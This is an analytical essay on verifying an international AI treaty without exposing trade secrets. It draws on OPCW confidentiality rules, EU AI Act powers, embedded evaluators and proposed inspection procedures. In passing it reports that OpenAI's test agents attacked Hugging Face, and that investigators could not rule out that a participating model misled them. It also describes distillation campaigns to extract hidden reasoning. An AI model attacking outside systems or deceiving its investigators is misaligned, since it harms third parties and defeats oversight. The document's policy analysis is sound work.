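An operator who refuses to open a job record may be protecting a customer or hiding a prohibited training run, and inspectors can't tell which without seeing the record. A treaty therefore has to settle who may declare something secret and what happens when the inspectors disagree.

### The rules for chemical inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has detailed confidentiality rules. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* contains the basic rules, and a longer policy (OPCW, 2017) sets out the procedures.

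Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state that supplies information decides whether it is confidential. The OPCW's Director-General can also treat information as confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the convention. But confidentiality only limits who may see the information. As with managed access, a state may not use confidentiality to hide a violation.

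Confidential information falls into three classes, depending on how much harm a leak would do. The data center examples in this table are suggestions and not part of the policy.

| Class | Harm from a leak | Chemical examples | Possible data center examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on verification results | Total number of chips |
| Protected | Substantial | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes | Map of the racks, monthly chip-hours by job size |
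| Highly protected | Serious | Samples, process diagrams, lists of customers and what they bought | Job records with customers' names, network flow records |

Inspectors can often use the most sensitive documents during a visit and leave them at the plant. Inside the OPCW, employees get access to confidential information on a need-to-know basis. Each position has a written description of the confidential information its holder may see, and the OPCW notifies a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see information about its territory. Inspectors' reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

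Employees sign secrecy agreements that expire five years after they leave, although the annex's ban on disclosure has no end date. These promises would be harder to enforce in AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many former AI inspectors would probably work for a competitor of the companies they had inspected. There they could use what they had learned without disclosing it in a form that an investigator could trace.

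If a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate. Employees who broke the rules face discipline, and in serious cases the Director-General can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. A chemical company might accept that risk, but an AI developer whose weights leaked could lose far more, so the parties to an AI treaty might have to agree on compensation in advance.

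A state dissatisfied with the investigation can turn to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five regions. The commission first tries to mediate. Its recommendations are not binding, although two states can agree beforehand to accept its decision.

This procedure deals mainly with leaks and would be too slow for an inspector who has been refused entry to a room. During a visit, inspectors must respect a refusal that is consistent with the state's rights and obligations. Whether a document is relevant to the convention depends on the circumstances, so the two sides have to negotiate.

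### Legal powers in the European Union

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself and request access, including to source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 78 requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets, request only data that they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it.

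The Commission has been able to use the powers in Articles 91 and 92 since August 2026. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and it can challenge the fine in court. The Commission and the courts can therefore settle disputes over access. Rival states have no regulator above them that could impose such a fine, so a treaty would need some other consequence for refusing.

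In the United States, outside evaluators' access still depends largely on AI companies' consent. Leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that calls for independent external auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary.

### Outsiders in OpenAI's records

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how access by consent can work. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine its internal records of the agents' behavior. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They published a joint report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how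 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report had 37 pages and theirs had 91.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their agreement covered seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

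The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's own list of what such investigators need. The team at OpenAI got only some of what METR listed.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What the team had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One model, but not the internal one behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts of the agents' actions | About 80 at first and about 1,300 in the end, with a little activity missing |
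| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origin of the behavior in training was out of scope |

The number of transcripts grew because the team could test whether the set was complete against a second record, the messages that the agents had left for one another. The team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the team could trace only three of those in the roughly 285 transcripts it had by then, though OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI supplied a larger set for the third visit, and the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and found a likely author for six more.

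Treaty inspectors could test a job log the same way if they drew the sample from a record harder for the inspected party to alter, such as readings from a sealed power meter.

OpenAI let the team describe the scope and terms of its work but could redact any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while the team's private report had more than 100. It also removed details of how the internal model was trained and used. In return, the published report opens with a statement from Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

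A treaty could adopt that kind of statement. Other governments couldn't see the redacted passages, but they would know whether someone who had seen them considered them important. The statement's value depends on how independent that person is. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

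The team also had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The team couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. Inspectors from a rival state would have even more reason to bring their own software for reading records, and that software would be easier to accept if it ran in a sealed evaluation environment.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law after serious incidents.

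### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late, because problems like the Hugging Face incident arise much earlier in development.

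Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

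These terms give the company less control than OpenAI had in August, when it could redact almost anything non-public. They also differ from the terms of an earlier METR report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says those companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control.

METR is so far the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators conduct narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter.

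OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because they don't provide employee-level access.

Anthropic's terms for an embedded evaluator are a useful model for separating what an outsider may see from what the outsider may publish. Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly for commercial reasons. An inspector checking a limit on training would need some of the same information, but could read it on site and report only whether the company complied. An embedded evaluator is still a poor substitute for a treaty inspector, because the company chose to let the evaluator in and could presumably end the arrangement.

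### Questions for staff

Employees can explain what records leave unclear, such as whether two jobs trained the same model. But an engineer who can answer a legitimate question usually knows many trade secrets too, so inspectors have to limit their questions to compliance with the rule.

| Rule | Suitable question | Question that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training | Did this job continue training a model from an earlier job? | What did you change before you restarted it? |
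| No training at the site | Did any job here change a model's weights? | Which customers run models here? |
| Only approved models may run | Who can replace the model on these servers, and where do they record the change? | How does the new model differ from the old one? |
| Tests before deployment | When did the tests end, and when did customers first get access? | Which training method fixed the problems that the tests found? |

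The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview plant staff with the inspected state's representatives present. The state may object to a question as irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the inspectors submit the question in writing and can note any refusal in their report. These rules protect secrets well, but they make it hard for an employee to disclose a violation, because a government official is listening.

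Baker and colleagues propose that the parties to an AI treaty agree on interview questions in advance. Inspectors could then question staff in private, and the host could check the notes for trade secrets afterward, with names removed. In a team of five, the answers might still reveal who gave them. Inspectors should therefore interview everyone in the team or choose people at random, so that being interviewed doesn't mark anyone as an informant.

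A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might hesitate to speak even in a country with independent courts. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

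A written list of permitted disclosures would make such disputes less likely. Before an interview, the company could release the employee from any confidentiality agreement that covers the listed questions. The company could also be required to tell the inspectors if it dismissed or demoted anyone they had interviewed in the past two years, and to give its reasons to an independent reviewer.

None of this would protect someone whose own government wants to punish them or their family. Witnesses may also be mistaken, resentful or lying, and Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detection could be abused. Inspectors should therefore use interviews mainly to decide which records to check next.

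### From an anomaly to full access

Most anomalies will have innocent causes, so inspectors shouldn't demand the most sensitive evidence first. Suppose meters show that 5,000 chips ran near full power for ten days while the job log listed them as idle. That is 1.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The parties could agree on four steps for resolving such a discrepancy, with deadlines counted from the day of the alarm.

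| Step | What the operator provides | What inspectors learn | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A written account, for example that technicians were testing repaired chips | Very little | 2 days |
| Sampled records | Maintenance and job records for 50 of the servers, chosen at random | Some details of how the site operates | 1 week |
| Sealed review | The code and data behind a sample of the work, for computers in the sealed environment to run again | Whether the account is true | 3 weeks |
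| Full access | The disputed files and the staff who worked on them | Potentially everything about that work | 6 weeks |

Every step would cover only the servers and dates in question. The parties should decide in advance what evidence is enough to close a case, or inspectors could keep asking for more. For instance, if the repair records for all 50 servers match the operator's account, the inspectors would stop there.

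Six weeks is a long time when 29,000 chips can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. It may still be too short for a complicated case, since METR and Redwood took four weeks from agreement to publication with a cooperative company. The operator should therefore put copies of the relevant files under joint seal on the first day. The parties could also keep the chips in question switched off until the case closes, which would encourage the operator to answer quickly but make a false alarm expensive.

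### When the operator refuses

Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that the other parties could presume it indicates a substantive one, as in nuclear nonproliferation. That presumption would be too harsh if applied to every file an operator withholds, because some refusals will be honest. A fairer rule would let the operator refuse a particular item if, by the deadline, it named the item, gave a reason from a list in the treaty, and offered other evidence of compliance. If the inspectors found that evidence unconvincing, the case would move to the next step. A refusal at the last step would count as a procedural violation.

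Under a ceiling on training, inspectors could also count any disputed chip time toward the ceiling. In the example, the operator could keep its secret but would lose 1.7 percent of its allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company might gladly accept that loss to protect a new training method. This wouldn't work at a site where all training is banned, because there is no allowance to reduce.

Refusals also measurably weaken random sampling. If inspectors check 300 records and all are in order, they can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of all the records are false. If the operator withholds six of the 300 and the inspectors treat those six as possibly false, they can be equally confident only that the share is less than about 4 percent. To get back to 1 percent, they would need a larger sample or another way to verify the six.

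### False accusations and false secrets

A state could accuse a rival of a violation just to get a look at its newest model. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this kind of abuse by letting its Executive Council, made up of member states, stop a challenge inspection it considers frivolous or abusive if three-quarters of the council's members vote to do so within 12 hours. An agreement between only the United States and China would have no neutral members to hold such a vote.

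States may also fail to accuse when they should. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. They also studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution about 47 percent of the time. Their findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated when inspectors come from such an institution, which is a good reason for two rivals to involve an outside body, though few have.

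Automatic triggers would produce many false alarms if they relied on hardware readings like those that classifiers use to detect training. An alarm should therefore lead only to a request for an explanation. The parties could require the outside body's approval before inspectors see anything beyond sampled records, and limit the number of such cases per year. When a case ends without evidence of a violation, the inspectors should say so publicly. Under a similar OPCW rule for alleged leaks, the Director-General's report must exonerate the accused if the investigation finds no breach.

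The operator could list its sensitive rooms, files and equipment before the first inspection, which would make it harder to use secrecy as a pretext for refusing access. The OPCW already classifies some information in advance in its agreements for individual facilities. A data center operator that wanted to add an item to the list just after an alarm would then have to justify it, though it might have a good reason, such as a new customer.

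If the two sides still disagreed, a referee could look at the item and tell the inspectors only whether it belongs to the category of secret that the operator claims. The parties could choose a pool of referees before any dispute, as the OPCW does with its Confidentiality Commission, and let each side reject a few names. Like an inspector, a referee with enough expertise to recognize a false claim could also remember a genuine secret.

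## Rules whose subject is itself a trade secret

Access rules and referees can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but they help less when the rule is about the secret itself. If states banned a certain model design, for example, inspectors would have to learn something about the design of every large model. Sometimes a narrower question avoids this problem. Inspectors who aren't allowed to ask how a model works might still be able to ask whether it uses the banned design.

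### Reinforcement learning

Much of reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use by customers, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing between reinforcement learning and pretraining.

The few public figures suggest that reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. It also reports that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3. A tenfold increase for DeepSeek's model, with pretraining unchanged, would have raised reinforcement learning to 27 percent of the combined total. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied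 and a fairly weak source, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain its base model.

A training limit that counted only pretraining would miss much of the training that improves models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came entirely from later training.

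Competitors would like to know what share of its computing budget a developer spends on reinforcement learning, because the best share is expensive to find. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) developed a formula that predicts a model's performance and used it to compare 400 ways of splitting each computing budget. The best share rose with the budget. A leading developer's split would therefore be a useful hint for a company that can't afford experiments at that scale.

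An inspector may also need to know what share of chip time went to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer used 100 million chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If all the hours went into pretraining at 35 percent, the total is 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over a ceiling of 10²⁶. If half went into reinforcement learning at 20 percent, the total is 9.9 × 10²⁵, just under the ceiling. The developer can't show that it complied without evidence of the split.

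A sealed evaluation environment could read the job records and release only a "pass". But if it used the same two speeds, a competitor who knew the number of chip-hours could work out from the pass that at least 48 percent of them went into reinforcement learning. A cruder rule would avoid this by counting every chip-hour at 35 percent. Inspectors would never need to know how the chip-hours were split, but for a developer that did only reinforcement learning at 20 percent, the rule would count 1.75 times the actual operations.

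Under a ban on training at a site, inspectors could check only whether the weights on the chips changed. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts at the tasks keep receiving updated weights. Regular hashes of the loaded weights would show these changes without revealing the tasks, which are themselves valuable. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring programs that models train on. A bandwidth limit would also help, because it would make each update take far too long to load.

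Neither check would catch a site that writes attempts with an unchanged model and sends them to another site for training, so inspectors would have to find out whether the text went to customers or to a scoring program. Safety tests also score a model's answers, so inspectors would also need to know what happened to the scores. The sealed environment could trace a random sample of the text and report only whether more than, say, 1 percent ended up in training. That would keep the exact share secret, but the inspected party would have to supply records from both sites.

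### Rules about method

Cankaya lists rules that the United States, China and other countries might agree on. One would require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. It would also bar them from building frontier "neuralese" models, which reason in internal numbers instead of words, or at least from using such models for high-stakes decisions or giving them tools that act on the world.

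Such a rule concerns the model's architecture and its reasoning, and companies guard both. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the reasoning steps a model writes before answering can contain information the answer leaves out. This makes them especially valuable for training another model, so OpenAI tries to keep users from extracting them.

A narrower question about the architecture is whether the model carries anything except text from one step of its reasoning to the next. The sealed computers that re-run requests could help answer it, because a model that did extra reasoning in hidden numbers between tokens would need additional steps, which should show up in the re-run. Inspectors would learn nothing about the model's design except that it has no such steps. The parties would have to agree on how much computing a model may do per token, because every language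 model does some of its work in numbers that people can't read.

A rule that lists forbidden architectures can cover only the designs states know about, and a company that invented a new one might have to describe it to find out whether it was legal. Banning a general property, such as hidden reasoning between tokens, would be better than naming particular designs.

Readable reasoning is harder to check. Under Cankaya's definition, the model must need its written reasoning to do its tasks, the reasoning must accurately reflect the model's goals and actions, and human supervisors must be able to follow it almost in real time. The first condition could be tested in a sealed environment by removing parts of the reasoning and measuring how much worse the answers get. But clear and useful reasoning can still leave out why the model chose an action, so accuracy needs a different test.

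Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests that developers could use confidential computing to demonstrate that their models won't lie to customers and regulators in their reasoning. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, warning that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if the security problems are solved, because the science of testing models is at an early stage. Their caution seems right for this rule, since confidential computing can keep a test secret, but someone still has to invent a test that works.

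### Ceilings and better algorithms

A ceiling on training operations limits AI capability less as developers learn to do more with each operation. According to RAND, the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The rate of improvement since then is less clear, especially for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, but thinks it has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3.

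The table shows how much the rate matters for a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. Only the eight-month row uses RAND's estimate, and the others are for comparison.

| Time for the computing needed to halve | What 10²⁶ FLOP would be worth after two years, in today's FLOP | Ceiling that would keep performance at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
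| 12 months | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

To choose the right row, the parties would need to know how efficient the best secret methods are. Much of the evidence is in records of experiments, which a ceiling on individual training runs may not cover. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs made up less than half of research computing costs at both MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that disclosed those costs before going public.

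The parties could avoid needing the secret by lowering the ceiling on a fixed schedule, such as by half every eight months. If the true halving time were six months, the ceiling would be twice as loose as intended after two years and four times as loose after four. If it were 12 months, the ceiling would be too strict by the same factors. Errors of that size are uncomfortable but might be acceptable if the parties reviewed the schedule every two years. Aarne and Petrie (2025) recommend a similar approach in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* for the technical thresholds that determine which chips an agreement covers. They expect those thresholds to be imperfect and to need renegotiation.

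Measurement would be more accurate. Each party could put recent models into a sealed environment, along with evidence of how much computing their training took. Software would test the models and release only a new ceiling, rounded to a factor of two. In an agreement between two states, however, if the more efficient side's results determined the ceiling, the other side could still estimate how far behind it was by comparing the ceiling with its own results.

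A sudden breakthrough is the hardest case. No one can write a schedule that anticipates it, and the company that made it would have a strong reason to keep its best model out of the tests. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress as a core difficulty of verification.

### Tests that could train a rival

Before a model goes into service, testers have to ask it questions, and its answers can become training data for another model. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. It is common and often legitimate; a company may, for example, train a small model on the answers of its own large one. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model without permission.

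OpenAI made several accusations of this kind in 2026. In February, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defenses, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, begun in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fit the pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

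OpenAI did not say how many of these requests succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, and was unsure whether all the users belonged to one operation. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic published its own accusation in September that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's models in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

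On November 20, OpenAI reported that it was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. It also tested its new defenses against automated attacks. The average success rate in recovering reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These are the company's own tests, and they measure only the theft of reasoning, though a rival can also learn from ordinary answers.

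An experiment by OpenAI suggests that a model's hidden reasoning is useful for training another model, but not consistently. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw summaries like those shown to users. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After further reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when both copies could use the most computing tested. With less computing, the copy trained on summaries did better.

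Treaty tests can expose far fewer answers than a distillation campaign. Just Security describes a campaign attributed to MiniMax that involved over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. A test with 10,000 questions would produce less than a thousandth as many. Testers could also leave the answers in the sealed environment and receive only a score or a pass. The sealed environment protects the tester too, because, as Harack notes, a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. He cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic jointly inspected code and then ran it on private data from more than one organization.

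This works well for questions that software can score, but expert testers who look for unexpected behavior have to read each answer before deciding what to ask next. They could do so in a guarded room and leave their notes there, as other inspectors would. They might remember a few striking answers, but not enough to train a model. An outside tester with ordinary online access would be harder to control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that the questioning methods used in distillation also have harmless purposes, so a company couldn't always tell from the questions alone whether someone was testing its model thoroughly or copying it.

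### Banned uses

Cankaya's proposed ban on uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns could also cover giving people without approval help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He considers the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect. The evidence is in customers' requests, which may contain medical questions, unpublished research or military plans.

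Software in the sealed environment could read a sample and release only verdicts. Cankaya wants the system to handle millions of workloads a day with little human involvement, but he acknowledges that the purpose of a request can be hard to define in a program. If the software checked a million requests a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, then 1,000 innocent requests a day would need another look, and somebody might have to read them or ask the customers to explain.

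Reading the request may not settle the question either. The same political message could be open advertising or part of a covert campaign, depending on who publishes it and under what name. To tell which, the inspector would need the customer's identity and perhaps information from outside the data center. For this kind of use, a complete record of the computation can reveal too many secrets and still lack the evidence the inspector needs.

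Inspectors could instead check that the operator applied an agreed filter to every request. They would review the filter and confirm that the correct version was running, but they would not see what it found. OpenAI already uses software to screen requests and outputs for attempts to extract reasoning, so a large developer would be familiar with the idea. This check would work best against customers who misuse a model without the operator's knowledge. If the operator's own government were behind the misuse, the other side would have much less reason to trust how the operator handled the results.

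Scher and Thiergart suggest training the model itself to refuse requests that would violate an international agreement. Inspectors could test its refusals before approving it and afterward check only that the approved model was running. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of substantial research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. Inspectors relying on this check would also miss any violation that the model failed to recognize.

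### Coarse rules, sealed review or wider disclosure

One response to these difficulties is to choose rules that inspectors can check from hardware. Scher and Thiergart come closest to this position. They consider bandwidth limits especially promising because inspectors could enforce them without access to code, and they use the amount of pretraining as a stand-in for risk. But they present this as a substitute for their ideal agreement, which might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. They consider that too hard to specify with current knowledge.

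Cankaya objects that coarse measurements reveal little about whether a party follows rules on methods, approved models or uses. He is right, but he also expects the rules states negotiate to depend largely on what they can verify. A supporter of coarse rules could reply that states should therefore start with chips and networks, even if this leaves methods and uses unregulated. This reply is strongest for an agreement meant to stop very large training runs, and weak if the main danger is what people do with models that already exist.

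Cankaya and Harack put more hope in automated review. Harack argues that people remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine a program to confirm that it keeps and sends only what the task requires. Rival states could then check compliance with detailed rules without revealing their secrets to each other. He concedes that today's confidential computing might not withstand a determined attack by a great power, and proposes a neutral data center that both sides oversee. Aarne and Petrie would build the checks into the hardware, with an extra processor that produces verifiable claims about what an AI chip has done. If rival blocs couldn't agree on one trusted design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

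These proposals deal mainly with whether a computer will protect secret information and run the agreed test, so they depend on the parties having a test to run. Software can count operations or compare a model with an approved list, but applying the phrases "accurately reflects the model's goals" and "covert influence" takes judgment. Inconclusive results are also a problem. Cankaya wants a procedure that discloses more and more information until the parties can attribute a discrepancy to error or malice. If the rule concerns a secret method, the last step could expose that method.

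The third position is that some rules offer no way to separate what inspectors need from what companies hide, so states must accept either weaker rules or wider disclosure. In 1993, the US Office of Technology Assessment expected an unavoidable tradeoff of this kind for chemical inspections. On AI, Scher and Thiergart again come closest to this position, though their tone is more optimistic. They argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. If governments want an agreement before sealed review is ready, they will have to accept more disclosure to keep the stricter rules.

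Harack could answer that this trade-off is temporary, since he expects a more complete set of verification tools to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. He may well be right about reinforcement learning and pre-deployment tests, because inspectors can ask for a number or a score and the remaining problem is protecting the evidence behind it. A better computer would help less with a rule on honest reasoning. Until researchers can define and measure honesty, the parties could either require only that models write their reasoning in ordinary language, a weaker rule that is easier to check, or let foreign experts read large samples of the reasoning that companies now hide even from their own customers.
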